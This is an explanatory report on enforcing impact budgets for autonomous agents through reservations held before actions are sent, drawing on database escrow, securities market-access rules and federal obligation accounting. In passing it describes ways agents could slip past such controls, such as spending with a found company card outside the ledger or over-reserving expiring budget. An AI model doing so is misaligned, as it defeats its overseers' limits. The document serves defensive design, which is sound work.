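# Counting pending and unsettled commitments when limiting an autonomous agent's total impact

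## Why a budget that counts only finished effects can be overrun

An autonomous agent is a computer program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions without a person approving each one. It may place orders, send messages, delete files or start other agents. An impact budget caps the agent's total effect over a set period or task. The budget is often measured in money, but it can use any quantity that adds up, such as messages sent or records deleted. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, counts each action as the loss likely to remain after all possible cancellation, refunds and recovery.

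A budget keeps a running total, which permissions and per-action limits cannot do. In a simulation by Mohammadi, fifty purchasing agents each had a $50,000 limit per order, and their company could tolerate $250,000 of exposure. When a price alert gave all of them a reason to buy at once, every purchase passed its own check, but the fleet's final exposure averaged 2.4 times what the company could tolerate.

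The person or organization answerable for the agent sets the budget, and software that the agent cannot alter enforces it. This software is usually the runtime, the program that runs the agent and carries out the actions it requests. It keeps a ledger, a record outside the agent of what the agent has spent and what it has committed to spend. These duties can be split further. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for language-model agents, the runtime deducts tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and tool calls from the budget, but it has no model prices, so the surrounding application has to deduct the dollars. An early version kept running after the dollar budget reached zero, and the next release fixed this.

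Limits can also go unenforced at a much larger scale. On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of erroneous orders into the US stock market. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the orders pushed a Knight account past its position limit. That limit was not connected to any control that could block new orders, and the firm relied on people to watch its exposure. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges over the incident from the US securities regulator, the SEC (2013).

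### The life of an action

A ledger that blocks actions still needs a rule for when to count an action, because each action passes through roughly seven stages.

| Stage | Purchase order | Queued job | Delegated subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent asks to buy pumps | The agent asks to send a mailing tonight | The agent asks for a helper to equip a workshop |
| Authorized | The budget check approves the order | The budget check approves the mailing | The budget check approves the helper's allowance |
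| Sent | The order leaves for the supplier | The request leaves for the queue | The instructions leave for the helper |
| Accepted | The supplier confirms | The queue stores the job | The helper starts work |
| Completed | The pumps arrive | The mailing goes out | The helper reports back |
| Settled | The invoice fixes the cost | A log shows how many messages went out | Every order the helper placed has a known cost |
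| Final | The return and dispute periods end | No retry can send the mailing again | Every order the helper placed is final |

Real systems merge or reorder some of these stages. For example, many suppliers want payment before they ship. The stages that matter for a budget come after authorization. A pending commitment is an authorized action that may still take effect but whose outcome is still open. An effect is settled once it has happened and its size is known. Finality comes later, when the outcome can no longer change through the ordinary working of the system that carries out the action. A customer can return delivered pumps, and a card issuer can reverse a payment, so a ledger may have to correct an amount it has already booked as settled.

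Information can go missing between sending an action and settling it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime for agents that keep working across many tasks, records what it is about to do before it contacts the outside service. Afterwards it classifies the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. The unknown class exists because the runtime can crash after the service has acted but before the reply arrives. Zhang does not treat a timeout, a missing reply or a dead process as evidence that nothing happened. For budget purposes, an action with an unknown outcome is still pending, even though it may look abandoned.

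A purchase order can stay pending for months. The Institute for Supply Management (ISM), an American association of purchasing professionals, asks manufacturers how far ahead they make purchase commitments. ISM's *Manufacturing PMI® at 53.3%* (2026) gives June averages of 48 days for maintenance and operating supplies, 84 days for production materials and 171 days for capital equipment. For capital equipment, 27% of respondents said they commit a year or more ahead.

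Computing jobs are usually quicker, though a job scheduled for next month stays open until then. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions in the software around a model, plans for single tool calls that run for ten minutes. It also lists a worse case, in which the connection to the model drops halfway through a reply and the runtime discards the reply, but a command the reply had already started keeps running under an identifier the model never received. Asking the agent what is outstanding would not reveal that command, which is a good reason to keep the ledger outside the agent.

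A delegated subtask isn't settled until the slowest thing it started has finished. A helper agent might work for ten minutes, order production materials and shut down, leaving the subtask unsettled for nearly three months with no running process to query. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) list partly completed purchases among the things that outlast the session in which they began. They argue that outside commitments must remain traceable to the internal record that authorized them.

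### A purchasing agent with $10,000

Take a purchasing agent with a budget of $10,000. It has $6,000 of settled purchases and $3,000 of open orders, and it proposes a new order for $2,500. A budget that counts only settled effects does this sum:

$6,000 + $2,500 = $8,500

That is under the cap, so the order goes out. If the open orders also complete, the total becomes:

$6,000 + $3,000 + $2,500 = $11,500

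The agent broke no rule at any step, but the check counted only settled effects. It should have measured exposure, which is settled effects plus whatever the pending commitments could still add. Exposure was already $9,000 before the new proposal, leaving room for another $1,000.

The overrun can grow well beyond $1,500. After the $2,500 order goes out, the settled total is still $6,000, so a second $2,500 order passes the same check. Until something settles, the check limits each order to $4,000 but does not limit the number of orders. The size of the overrun therefore depends on how fast the agent commits money and how slowly the money settles. Suppose an agent with a fresh $10,000 budget orders $500 of maintenance supplies a day, and each order takes 48 days to settle. The agent has committed the whole budget by day 20, but the settled total does not reach $10,000 until about day 68, by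 which time the agent has authorized roughly $34,000.

Mohammadi tested this kind of control in the simulation of fifty purchasing agents, using a circuit breaker that halted the whole fleet once observed loss reached the limit. The fleet's final loss was 1.03 times the limit with instant observation and 2.2 times the limit with a delay of fifty time steps. The simulated buying burst also lasted fifty steps, so the delayed breaker reacted after most of the burst had passed, and a more gradual rise in demand would presumably have caused a smaller overrun. The small overrun with instant observation is harder to attribute to the burst, because this kind of breaker registers a loss only after the irreversible action has gone through.

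Deployed agents have the same problem with their own running costs. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending on model calls from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. In the worst case, one user unintentionally spent about $2,150. Because Khan searched the trackers for failures, the collection shows that overruns recur across independent projects, but not how common they are. The remedies in use mostly track spending as it accumulates, so they record the cost of a call only after the agent has paid for it.

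Sometimes the cost never becomes known. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) describes an experiment with 221 model requests, six of which never had a confirmed charge. The known charges came to about 12 cents. Counting the six at the maximum they could have cost raises the total to about 36 cents, so fewer than 3% of the requests account for two thirds of the upper figure. The true total was probably closer to 12 cents, since the six maximums average about four cents each and a confirmed request cost well under a tenth of a cent. But a cap has to cover the full 36 cents, because it limits the most that could have been spent.

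### The basic rule

The remedy is to set budget aside before the action leaves. A reservation is an amount of budget held for one pending commitment from before the runtime sends the action until the ledger settles or releases it. Write B for the budget, S for settled effects, R for the sum of all live reservations, and r for the reservation that the new action needs. The runtime may authorize the action only if

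S + R + r ≤ B

In the example, $6,000 + $3,000 + $2,500 exceeds $10,000, so the runtime rejects the order. An order of $1,000 or less would pass. Mohammadi applies the same inequality at several levels at once, so an action has to fit the budget of the agent, of its workflow, and of the organization that owns both.

The rule works because S + R never exceeds B. Both S and R start at zero. Authorizing an action adds r to R, but only after the test confirms that the sum will stay within B. When the action settles, the ledger removes r from R and adds the actual cost to S, so S + R does not grow if the actual cost is no more than r. Releasing a reservation reduces the sum. Since no pending commitment can add more than its reservation, the final total cannot exceed B even if every open order completes.

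That argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that every effect passes through the ledger. If an agent finds a company card number in a shared folder, it can spend money that is never recorded in S or R, and the inequality will still hold while the real total rises. Khan argues that code outside the trusted part can always bypass spending controls that run inside the client program.

The other assumption is that no effect exceeds its reservation, but a supplier may add freight and tax to a $2,500 order. For model calls, a program can normally cap the length of a reply and reserve the price of the longest one allowed. Khan found that this fails for reasoning models because their providers also bill for hidden reasoning text that the cap does not cover. When Mohammadi halved the charges in the simulation, making reservations too small, real exposure passed the limit in 32% of runs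 while the ledger showed nothing wrong.

Checking the budget and reserving from it must also be one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents can both see the same $1,000 of free budget and both spend it. Khan tested this pattern with several helper agents sharing one budget. The unprotected version exceeded its cap in all 30 runs, while an ordinary counter with a proper lock never did.

Even with these measures in place, the rule limits only the total recorded in the ledger. A $900 order for the wrong solvent fits the budget but might still ruin a production line. According to Mohammadi, the ledger guarantees a bound on declared charges, but a bound on real losses depends on whether somebody assigned the right charge to each action.

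The rule can waste budget. If the supplier cancels the $3,000 of open orders, the agent could have placed its $2,500 order and finished at $8,500. In Mohammadi's simulation, the budgeted fleet never passed the limit in 300 runs, but its real exposure averaged only 0.48 times that limit, largely because each reservation covered a near-worst case and most purchases turned out better. Routine orders before the buying burst went through in full, but only 14% of the burst did. A more serious drawback was that once the burst had used up the budget, later orders, including routine ones, had to wait for the next budget period. Whether that is too cautious depends on how bad an overrun would be, and someone who can comfortably absorb $11,500 should probably set a higher cap.

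### Where the methods come from

These ideas predate AI agents. Database designers have long had to let many users draw on one quantity, such as the seats on a flight or the stock in a warehouse, without selling the same unit twice. Locking the whole quantity for each customer is safe but slow. The escrow method, which Patrick O'Neil published in 1986, sets aside only the amount that each unfinished transaction might need. Mohammadi takes the cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling from that line of work.

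Finance has the same problem, with longer delays and larger sums. A trade exposes a firm to loss from the moment the order can execute, before cash and securities change hands, so brokers and lenders measure both what a customer owes now and what the customer could come to owe. The US market access rule, which Knight Capital broke, requires brokers to have controls that block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold before they enter the market. Much of what is known about discounting uncertain commitments, or letting opposite ones cancel, comes from finance.

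AI safety researchers came to this question by asking how to give a very powerful system a simple goal without having it rearrange the world to achieve it. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) propose that the system maximize U = u − μR, where u scores the task, R measures the system's impact (not reservations, as elsewhere in this report) and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They measure impact against a world in which the system was never switched on. This makes the restraint part of the agent's goal, whereas an impact budget leaves the goal alone and blocks actions from outside. The comparison also covers the predicted future, so an order that will arrive in March can count against the agent in January. This depends on defining R, which Armstrong and Levinstein treat as the first challenge for the approach.

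## Reserving budget before the action is sent

The rule S + R + r ≤ B protects a budget only if nothing else can change the ledger between the check and the reservation. This condition is easy to violate when several agents share one budget and each action takes time.

### The check-then-act race

Take the purchasing budget again, with a cap of $10,000, $6,000 of settled purchases and $3,000 of open orders. Agent A wants to place a $900 order and agent B wants to place an $800 order. Suppose events happen in this sequence:

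1. A reads the ledger and finds $1,000 free.
2. B reads the ledger and also finds $1,000 free.
3. A's order passes the check at $9,900, so A sets total reservations to $3,900 and sends the order.
4. B's order passes the check at $9,800, so B sets total reservations to $3,800 and sends the order.

Real exposure is now $10,700, but the ledger shows $9,800. Both agents acted on a check that was out of date by the time they used it, which programmers call a check-then-act race. B also calculated its new total from the old figure of $3,000, overwriting A's reservation. This error is called a lost update. O'Neil's *Concurrency Control* illustrates lost updates with a joint bank account that holds $100. The two owners deposit $30 and $40 at the same moment, and the account ends up with $140 instead of $170.

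Fixing the lost update would not fix the race. If each agent added its own amount to the ledger's current total, the ledger would correctly show $10,700, but only after both orders had been sent. Reading the balance again just before writing doesn't help either. In the bank example, as O'Neil points out, the second process already reads the balance immediately before it writes, and the computer switches to the other process between the read and the write.

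The gap between checking the budget and recording the cost tends to be long with language-model agents. A simple program checks the budget, calls the model or the supplier, waits for a reply and then records the cost. Any agent that checks during the wait reads the old balance. If n agents check a free budget of F at once, they can commit up to nF in total, overspending by (n − 1)F. Ten agents that each read the same $1,000 balance could overspend by $9,000.

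### Reserve, act, record, release

The cure is to claim the money in the same step as the check:

1. **Reserve.** In one indivisible step, check that S + R + r ≤ B and, if it holds, add r to R and write an entry for this action in the ledger. If it does not hold, refuse the action.
2. **Act.** Send the order, job or request.
3. **Record.** Once the invoice or log fixes the actual cost a, remove r from R and add a to S.
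4. **Release.** The difference, r − a, returns to the free budget.

A step is indivisible if no other process can read or change the ledger partway through it. A program can ensure this with a lock, which only one process can hold at a time. A database can do it with a single update statement that adds r only if the new sum stays within the cap. Recording the actual cost and releasing the reservation should also happen in one indivisible step. If the ledger removed a $900 reservation before it added the $850 cost, another agent could reserve the same money in between.

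In the example, A's reservation raises exposure to $9,900, so B's $800 order fails the check. If A's goods turn out to cost $850, exposure drops to $9,850 and B can place an order of up to $150.

The program should hold the lock only while it updates the ledger. Holding it until the order settles would also protect the cap, but would block all other purchases for weeks. The program should also write the ledger entry to disk before sending the order. Otherwise, a crash after the order is sent could erase the reservation from memory, and the program would treat that money as available when it restarted.

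### What databases did before escrow

Databases group updates into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. A transaction commits if it succeeds. If it fails, it aborts and leaves the data as if it had never run. The standard way to protect a record was to lock all of it until the transaction using it had finished. O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986) describes two earlier ways to avoid these long locks.

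Fast Path, a feature of IBM's IMS database, goes back to design work from 1974 and 1975. A program specifies a condition, for example that at least 20 units are in stock, and a change, such as subtracting 20. The database tests the condition immediately, then tests it again at commit before making the change. Records stay unlocked almost the whole time, but passing the first test doesn't guarantee passing the second, because another transaction may take the stock before the commit. If the second test fails, the database can abort the transaction, but a purchasing agent may already have sent its order.

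Reuter's method counts each change as soon as the program requests it. Since any open transaction might still abort, the database stores a range of possible quantities instead of an exact one. A condition may hold across all of the range, part of it, or none of it. If it holds across all of the range, the commit is guaranteed not to fail for lack of stock. If it holds in only part, the transaction waits for others to finish.

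Waiting can cause deadlock, where transactions wait for one another and none can continue. A transaction may need several others to abort before enough stock is free, and O'Neil notes that detecting these deadlocks exactly is computationally hard. Reuter's paper also left unclear how to work out the true quantity if the machine lost its memory while several transactions were open.

### The escrow method

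The escrow method keeps Reuter's range but rejects a doubtful request immediately instead of making it wait. The program can then try again, request a smaller amount or give up. O'Neil designed the method for long transactions, including ones that pause while a person decides, so it suits purchase orders well.

A program asks to put an amount in escrow and may attach a condition, such as a minimum that must remain afterwards. If the database grants the request, it records the transaction, the amount reserved, the amount used so far and the condition in an entry called an escrow journal. The program can then use up to the reserved amount. The database returns the unused part when the transaction commits, or the full amount if it aborts. O'Neil compares this to a travel advance, where the traveller draws more than the trip may cost and can ask for a second advance later.

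The journals are attached to the quantity they affect, so they are written to disk with it. This solves the recovery problem, because after a crash the database can read what each open transaction had reserved. A program can also force its reservation to disk before continuing.

The database keeps three values for each quantity:

- **inf** is the lowest value the quantity could take under any combination of commits and aborts by the open transactions.
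- **val** is the value it will take if all of them commit.
- **sup** is the highest value it could take under any such combination.

When a transaction reserves C units for removal, inf and val fall by C, but sup does not change because the transaction might still abort. If the transaction commits after using U units, sup falls by U and any unused units are added back to inf and val. If it aborts, all C units are added back. A planned addition, such as a return of stock, raises val and sup immediately but raises inf only when it commits.

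The database grants a request only if its condition and those of all other open transactions would hold at the worst end of the range. Granted requests can then commit in any order, regardless of which others commit or abort.

### O'Neil's stock example as an impact budget

O'Neil works through an example with 100 units in stock and three transactions, T1, T2 and T3. The last column of the table below restates the example as an impact budget, at $100 per unit. The cap is $20,000, and agents have already spent $10,000 of it. T1 and T2 are purchases, and T3 is a $3,000 refund for an earlier purchase.

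| Step | inf | val | sup | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | $10,000 |
| T1 reserves 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $15,000 |
| T2 asks for 50, with at least 20 to remain: refusal | 50 | 50 | 100 | $15,000 |
| T2 reserves 20, with at least 30 to remain | 30 | 30 | 100 | $17,000 |
| T1 asks for 20 more, with at least 0 to remain: refusal | 30 | 30 | 100 | $17,000 |
| T3 plans to return 30, with at most 200 in stock | 30 | 60 | 130 | $17,000 |
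| T1 commits | 30 | 60 | 80 | $17,000 |
| T2 aborts | 50 | 80 | 80 | $15,000 |
| T3 commits | 80 | 80 | 80 | $12,000 |

T2 requests 50 units and requires that at least 20 be left over. T1 could abort and leave plenty, but if it commits, nothing will remain. The database assumes the worst case and refuses the request.

T1's request for 20 more meets its own condition, since at least 10 units would remain, but it fails because the database has already promised T2 that at least 30 will remain. T2 later aborts, so the refusal turns out to be unnecessary, though nobody could have known that when T1 asked.

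Once T3 has made its request, the three open transactions can end in eight combinations, which leave 30, 50, 60, 80, 80, 100, 110 or 130 units. The lowest of these is inf, the highest is sup, and 60 is val. The database never has to list the combinations, which would number more than a billion with 30 open transactions. Since the order of additions and subtractions doesn't affect the total, the total is always lowest when every removal commits and every return aborts.

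In the budget version, exposure is the cap minus inf. It stays at $17,000 when T1 commits, because $5,000 moves from reserved to settled. It also stays there until the refund arrives, so agents cannot spend the $3,000 early. T3's limit of 200 units matches the $20,000 cap, because free budget can never exceed the whole budget.

Ignoring refunds, inf equals B − S − R and sup equals B − S, so requiring inf to stay at or above zero is the same as the basic rule, S + R ≤ B. Counting only settled effects against the budget amounts to checking sup, the amount left if no open order settles.

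An impact budget usually doesn't need private conditions like T2's. O'Neil doubted that they were worth the extra complexity and thought that, for many uses, an administrator should set one limit for everybody. If the only condition had been that stock stay at or above zero, T2 would have got its 50 units on the first attempt.

### Why the cap holds

Induction proves that the basic rule keeps the ledger's total, E = S + R, from exceeding the cap B. The total starts at zero, and no step can raise it above B as long as each order's actual cost a is no more than its reservation r. The cap therefore holds regardless of which orders complete and in what sequence, which is O'Neil's guarantee.

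The race breaks the reservation step when another agent raises the total from E to E′ after a program tests E + r against the cap but before it adds r. The program then raises the total to E′ + r, which was never tested. If the test and the addition are one indivisible step, no other agent can change the total between them.

### Reservations in a current database

Oracle's database has offered lock-free reservation, a technique closely related to escrow, since version 23ai. Oracle's *Database Architecture* lists it as a feature of the current version, 26ai. According to Oracle's *Tables and Table Clusters*, a designer marks a numeric column as reservable and attaches a constraint, such as a minimum value. Many transactions can then add to or subtract from the same number without waiting for one another.

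Oracle's *Using Lock-Free Reservation* gives the example of a $25 purchase from an account that must keep at least $50. The database records a $25 reservation in a journal, lets the purchase proceed, and changes the balance only at commit. If the account holds $100, two such purchases can be open at once, but the database refuses a third even though the stored balance is still $100. An uncommitted deposit does not make room for another purchase, just as T3's planned return did not raise inf.

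A constraint can compare the reservable column with an ordinary one, and Oracle mentions spending limits as a typical case. If somebody lowers the limit after the database has approved a reservation, the transaction can still fail at commit. By then the supplier may already have the agent's order, and the abort would remove the record of real spending from the ledger.

A safer design would probably keep the free budget in the reservable column. The owner would then lower the cap by reserving from that column, as agents do, and could take back only money that no agent had claimed.

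### Evidence from the Token Budgets study

Agent developers have been rediscovering the need for reservations. Khan's catalog of overruns covers 21 GitHub projects, each with at least 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity) and either a budget setting or a user report of runaway costs. Khan also tested one remedy, a software library written in Rust.

A search of their issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop" produced 167 candidates, of which Khan kept 110. These are the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 entries in which the project's maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken control, 14 requests for a control, and five borderline cases. A second person labelled the entries independently and agreed with about 89% of the labels.

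To see whether the keyword search had created the pattern, Khan also looked at 20 popular agent projects chosen without using the keywords and found similar problems in 12. This check is weaker, since one person did all the labelling and most entries were based on an issue's title and first comment.

Reservations also limit how much of the budget an agent can use when it keeps retrying a failed step, because each new attempt needs its own reservation. Khan assigned 27 of the 110 entries to these retry loops and 11 to agents that hand work to several helpers, the group that includes the race. The second rater often disagreed about these causes, so the counts are approximate.

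#### Three helpers and one budget

In Khan's test of helpers sharing one budget, three helpers had 60 units between them, with each unit worth a thousandth of a cent, and called a model at the same time. The program estimated each call at 31 units, and the real cost was 23. Khan ran five versions 30 times each:

| Version | Budget | Helpers admitted | Total spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
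| Python counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three helpers found 60 units free before any of them had recorded its usage. When the helpers used a lock, one reserved 31 units, and the remaining 29 were too few for another.

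Of the four zeros, the locked Python counter's is the most informative, because that counter let some work run and still prevented an overrun. Splitting 60 units gave each helper 20, less than the estimate, so none of them ran. With 100 units, even the unprotected counter would have stayed within budget, since three calls cost 69. The locked Rust counter used a shorter prompt that cost one unit per call, so it could not have overspent either. Khan set the model's randomness to zero, which makes the 30 runs little more than one run repeated. He presents the test as a demonstration of the mechanism.

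It also shows that caution can block calls the budget could cover. Two calls would have used 46 units, which was within the budget, but the locked counter admitted only one. After that call settled, 37 units were free, enough for a second reservation, so a program that retried refused requests would have done more work with the same budget.

The Rust library's advantage is that the compiler rejects code that would let two helpers hold the same budget. The library relies on Rust's compiler tracking which part of a program owns each value. Khan translated the faulty pattern into Rust in three ways, and none compiled. A correct lock protects the cap just as well, but the programmer has to remember to write it.

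Reserving budget in advance also helps when there is only one agent. In a test with a two-cent cap and an agent stuck in a retry loop, each of five existing controls overspent in all 30 of its runs. Some limited the number of steps, which is a poor measure of cost, and the others checked the cost only after each call, so they allowed one call too many. Khan's library never overspent, and a four-line Python counter using the same estimates did equally well on single-agent tasks. The better statistical evidence is that none of 160 runs at four levels of model randomness broke the cap.

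#### How much to reserve

A reservation has to cover the cost of a call before anyone knows that cost. Khan compared three ways of estimating it:

| Estimate | Reserved amount relative to actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the request in bytes, with a safety margin | 6.20 times on average, median 2.51 | Negligible |
| Adaptive version of the byte estimate | Median 2.11 times | Negligible |
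| Direct token count | About 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

For the simple byte estimate, the average is far above the median, so a minority of calls must have had very oversized reservations.

This matters more when many calls run at once. If each call costs 10 cents but reserves 62, a $10 budget allows only 16 simultaneous calls, though it could pay for 100. If the calls run one after another, each reservation drops to the actual cost before the next call starts, so at most about 62 cents goes unused. A trial by Khan with a five-cent cap fits this pattern. The agent completed 22 of 40 tasks and stopped after spending 4.04 cents. Reservations averaged 5.64 times the actual cost. By that ratio, a typical call reserved about one cent, slightly more than was left in the budget.

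A low estimate is worse because it breaks the proof's condition that a ≤ r. Khan's Python simulation of the same method used a cruder estimate and overspent with two of the three model providers.

#### Where the bound fails

Reasoning models break the same condition because the bill includes their hidden reasoning, which Khan puts at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. If the ledger reserves for a 100-token answer, the provider could bill for several thousand tokens. Some providers let the customer cap hidden reasoning separately, so the ledger can reserve for it too. A cap of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents to the reservation for each call. Without such a cap, the ledger has no firm upper limit to reserve.

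The bound also depends on accurate reports of what each call cost. If a provider underreports the cost, the ledger releases money that the agent has already spent. Khan simulated this with 1,000 sessions at each level of error. When reports showed half the true usage, 666 sessions went over the cap, and the average overshoot across all sessions was 13.9%. When reports showed a fifth of the true usage, every session went over, by an average of 138%.

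Checking the ledger against the real bill after every three calls cut that last figure to 23%, though 593 sessions still went over. A ledger that never released the unused part of a reservation would not depend on these reports, but it would run out of budget much sooner.

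## When an action starts to count

The reservation must exist before the order is sent, but an order passes through several stages before that point and several more before anyone pays. Starting the count too late misses real commitments, but starting it too early fills the budget with orders that the agent will never place.

### Five possible entry points

| Count from | What can slip through | What it blocks needlessly |
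|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Nothing | Drafts and alternatives that the agent drops |
| Authorization | Nothing, if the check and the entry are one step | Approved orders that never go out |
| Sending | Approved orders still waiting to leave | Orders that the supplier declines |
| Acceptance | Orders awaiting the supplier's reply | Accepted orders that fall through |
| Execution | Every open order | Almost nothing |

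An early entry point also blocks whatever the later ones block, and a late one also misses whatever the earlier ones miss.

Suppose a budget has $1,000 uncommitted and the agent wants a pump that costs about $900. It finds five models and submits each to the budget check. If proposals count against the budget, the first model leaves too little for the agent to consider the other four. On a shared budget, an agent stuck in a loop could stop all the other agents from working just by making proposals.

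Authorization and sending happen at almost the same moment if the software sends each order immediately, but there is a gap between them when orders wait for a nightly batch. If the software checks orders at authorization but records them only at sending, the check-then-act race returns, and every order in the batch can pass against the same $1,000. Repeating the check at midnight would protect the cap, but some orders that the agent had treated as placed would then fail.

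When orders start to count at one of the later entry points, the uncounted amount is roughly the rate of ordering multiplied by the delay. For the agent described earlier, which orders $500 of supplies a day and waits 48 days for each order, a count that starts at execution misses about $24,000. If its suppliers confirm within three days, a count that starts at acceptance misses about $1,500.

By default, it is best to count an action from authorization, because it can then take effect without another decision by whoever enforces the budget. Whether an action can do so is also a useful test in less clear cases.

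### Why the SEC counts orders entered

US stockbrokers and their regulator, the SEC, argued over this choice in 2010. Brokers were letting customers send orders to exchanges under the brokers' identifiers, sometimes with no checks, although the brokers remained legally responsible for the trades. The SEC proposed the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, that January and received 47 comment letters. Nearly all supported the rule's aim, but several asked for more flexibility in how brokers measure credit and capital limits.

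Goldman Sachs wanted brokers to measure compliance on executed orders, either during the day or after the market closed. The SEC (2010) pointed out in the release adopting the rule that a broker would then block new orders and cancel open ones only after executions had broken the limit. The Securities Traders Association of New York and the technology firm FTEN preferred an algorithm that accounted for open orders, executions and cancellation rates. They were worried about liquidity, or how easily people can trade. Some firms post many orders and cancel most of them. If every open order used up credit, these firms might have to post fewer, leaving other traders with fewer orders to trade against.

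The SEC chose orders entered, mainly because of speed. Automated systems could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. At 300 shares an order and $20 a share, a faulty program would commit $6 million a second:

1,000 × 300 × $20 = $6,000,000

If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC also argued that the rule requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed a limit, which they can do only before the orders reach an exchange. That argument is partly circular, since the SEC wrote the requirement, but it shows the practical weakness of Goldman's proposal. A limit measured on executions can detect a breach but can't prevent the first one. The same is true of a limit measured on a purchasing agent's invoices, because the agent orders more slowly but the invoices take weeks to arrive.

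The SEC agreed with commenters that treating every order as a future trade can greatly overstate exposure, because some strategies predictably lead to executions on only a small percentage of orders. It still required brokers to count orders from the time they are entered, but let them count open orders at less than full value where reasonable risk models support the discount.

Under the rule, a broker still reduces the available limit as it submits orders, according to SEC staff guidance in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). The broker may not send an excessive order and immediately try to cancel it, because the order might execute first. After blocking an order, the broker may raise the limit if circumstances justify it, but it should document why.

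Compliance is uneven. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of a 2026 report by the brokers' self-regulatory body, reports that some firms lacked reasonable pre-trade limits. Others raised limits during the day without approval or failed to restore them afterwards. No choice of when an order starts to count can fix that second problem, because the firm is changing the cap itself. FINRA's examples of good practice include "hard" blocks that stop bond orders from reaching a trading system if they would breach a threshold.

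### A narrower rule in the EU

EU law has a similar but narrower provision. Article 15 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, in the copy on the UK government's legislation website, requires firms that trade by algorithm to immediately include all orders sent to a trading venue in their pre-trade limits.

Those limits are price collars, a maximum value and a maximum volume for orders, and a maximum number of messages. The value and volume limits are meant to stop unusually large orders, so the timing of earlier orders has little effect on them. The message limit is more like an impact budget, because every message adds to the total whether or not a trade follows.

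A separate paragraph of Article 15 covers credit and market risk limits but doesn't specify when an order starts to count against them. Firms must also block or cancel orders that could compromise their own risk thresholds, which would be hard to do without counting open orders. But the regulation's introduction assigns market and credit risk monitoring to post-trade controls. The EU rule is therefore a good precedent for counting messages when an agent sends them, but a weaker one for counting money at that point.

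### Obligations and payments in the US government

Governments commit money more slowly than traders do, and the delay before payment can be much longer. The US Congress grants agencies budget authority, which is legal permission to take on financial obligations, rather than voting directly on how much they pay out. According to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), the Antideficiency Act bars agencies from obligating or spending more than Congress has appropriated, unless another law specifically allows it.

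Agencies pay salaries one to three weeks after incurring the obligation, but payments for major construction and equipment can stretch over several years. In the President's budget for 2027, $1,567 billion of that year's payments, or 19%, come from authority granted in earlier years. An agency that tracked only its payments could sign far more contracts than it could afford before its accounts showed a problem.

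The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, distinguishes three stages in its 2005 budget glossary:

| Federal term | What happens | Equivalent for a purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The agency sets funds aside for an obligation it expects | The ledger holds $900 for a draft order |
| Obligation | The agency takes on a legal liability, for example by signing a contract | The order binds the buyer |
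| Outlay | The agency pays | The buyer pays the invoice |

A federal "commitment" is weaker than a pending commitment in an impact budget, because the agency hasn't yet bound itself to anything. An obligation is a closer match, because it uses up the appropriation before the agency pays out any cash.

An obligation can exist even before the government owes a definite sum. In its manual on appropriations law, GAO defines obligations to include legal duties that the other party can turn into a liability through actions the government doesn't control. This definition mattered in a 2003 dispute over AmeriCorps, a national service program that gives participants money for education. The agency in charge argued that its grants created no obligation for these awards until participants enrolled, since it could suspend enrollment. GAO concluded that the obligation began with the grant, because the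 organizations receiving it then decided how many people to enroll. It reasoned that if a right to cancel or modify were enough to avoid an obligation, no government contract with such a clause would create one.

GAO considers it just as improper to record too much as to record too little. When agencies record too much, they usually do so near the end of a fiscal year, to make expiring funds look as if they are already in use. An agent whose unused budget expires every month might have a similar incentive to reserve money for orders it doesn't need.

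Agencies can also set money aside before they are legally bound to pay it. Under an archived Defense Department accounting rule, for example, a contractor could start work under a preliminary letter while the parties negotiated the full contract. If the letter limited the department's liability to $3 million and the full contract was likely to cost $10 million, the department recorded $3 million as an obligation and the other $7 million as a commitment.

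### Recording a payment before it becomes possible

The same sequence can protect an agent's payment budget. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must attach to every tool call a mathematical proof that the call respects agreed limits. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if it is correct. The agent can reach the tools only through the Airlock.

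In their payment example, an outside provider issues payment instructions with spending limits, such as single-use virtual cards. To let the agent pay a merchant up to q, the Airlock works in this order:

1. It confirms that the total already reserved plus q is no more than the budget B.
2. It writes a ledger entry with a new identifier j, the merchant's name and the limit q.
3. It asks the provider to issue an instruction with the same identifier, merchant and limit.
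4. If it has to retry the request, it reuses j so that the provider doesn't issue a second instruction.

For each identifier, let rⱼ be the amount reserved in the ledger, uⱼ the limit issued by the provider and aⱼ the total charged so far. The proof shows that, at every moment,

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ

Before the provider issues the instruction, uⱼ is zero. By the time it does, the ledger already contains rⱼ, so the issued limit can't exceed the reservation. The provider keeps charges within that limit. Adding up all the payments gives

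total charged ≤ total reserved ≤ B

Reversing steps 2 and 3 would break the proof, because a merchant could briefly charge a card that didn't appear in the ledger. Waiting for a receipt before recording the payment would make that period longer.

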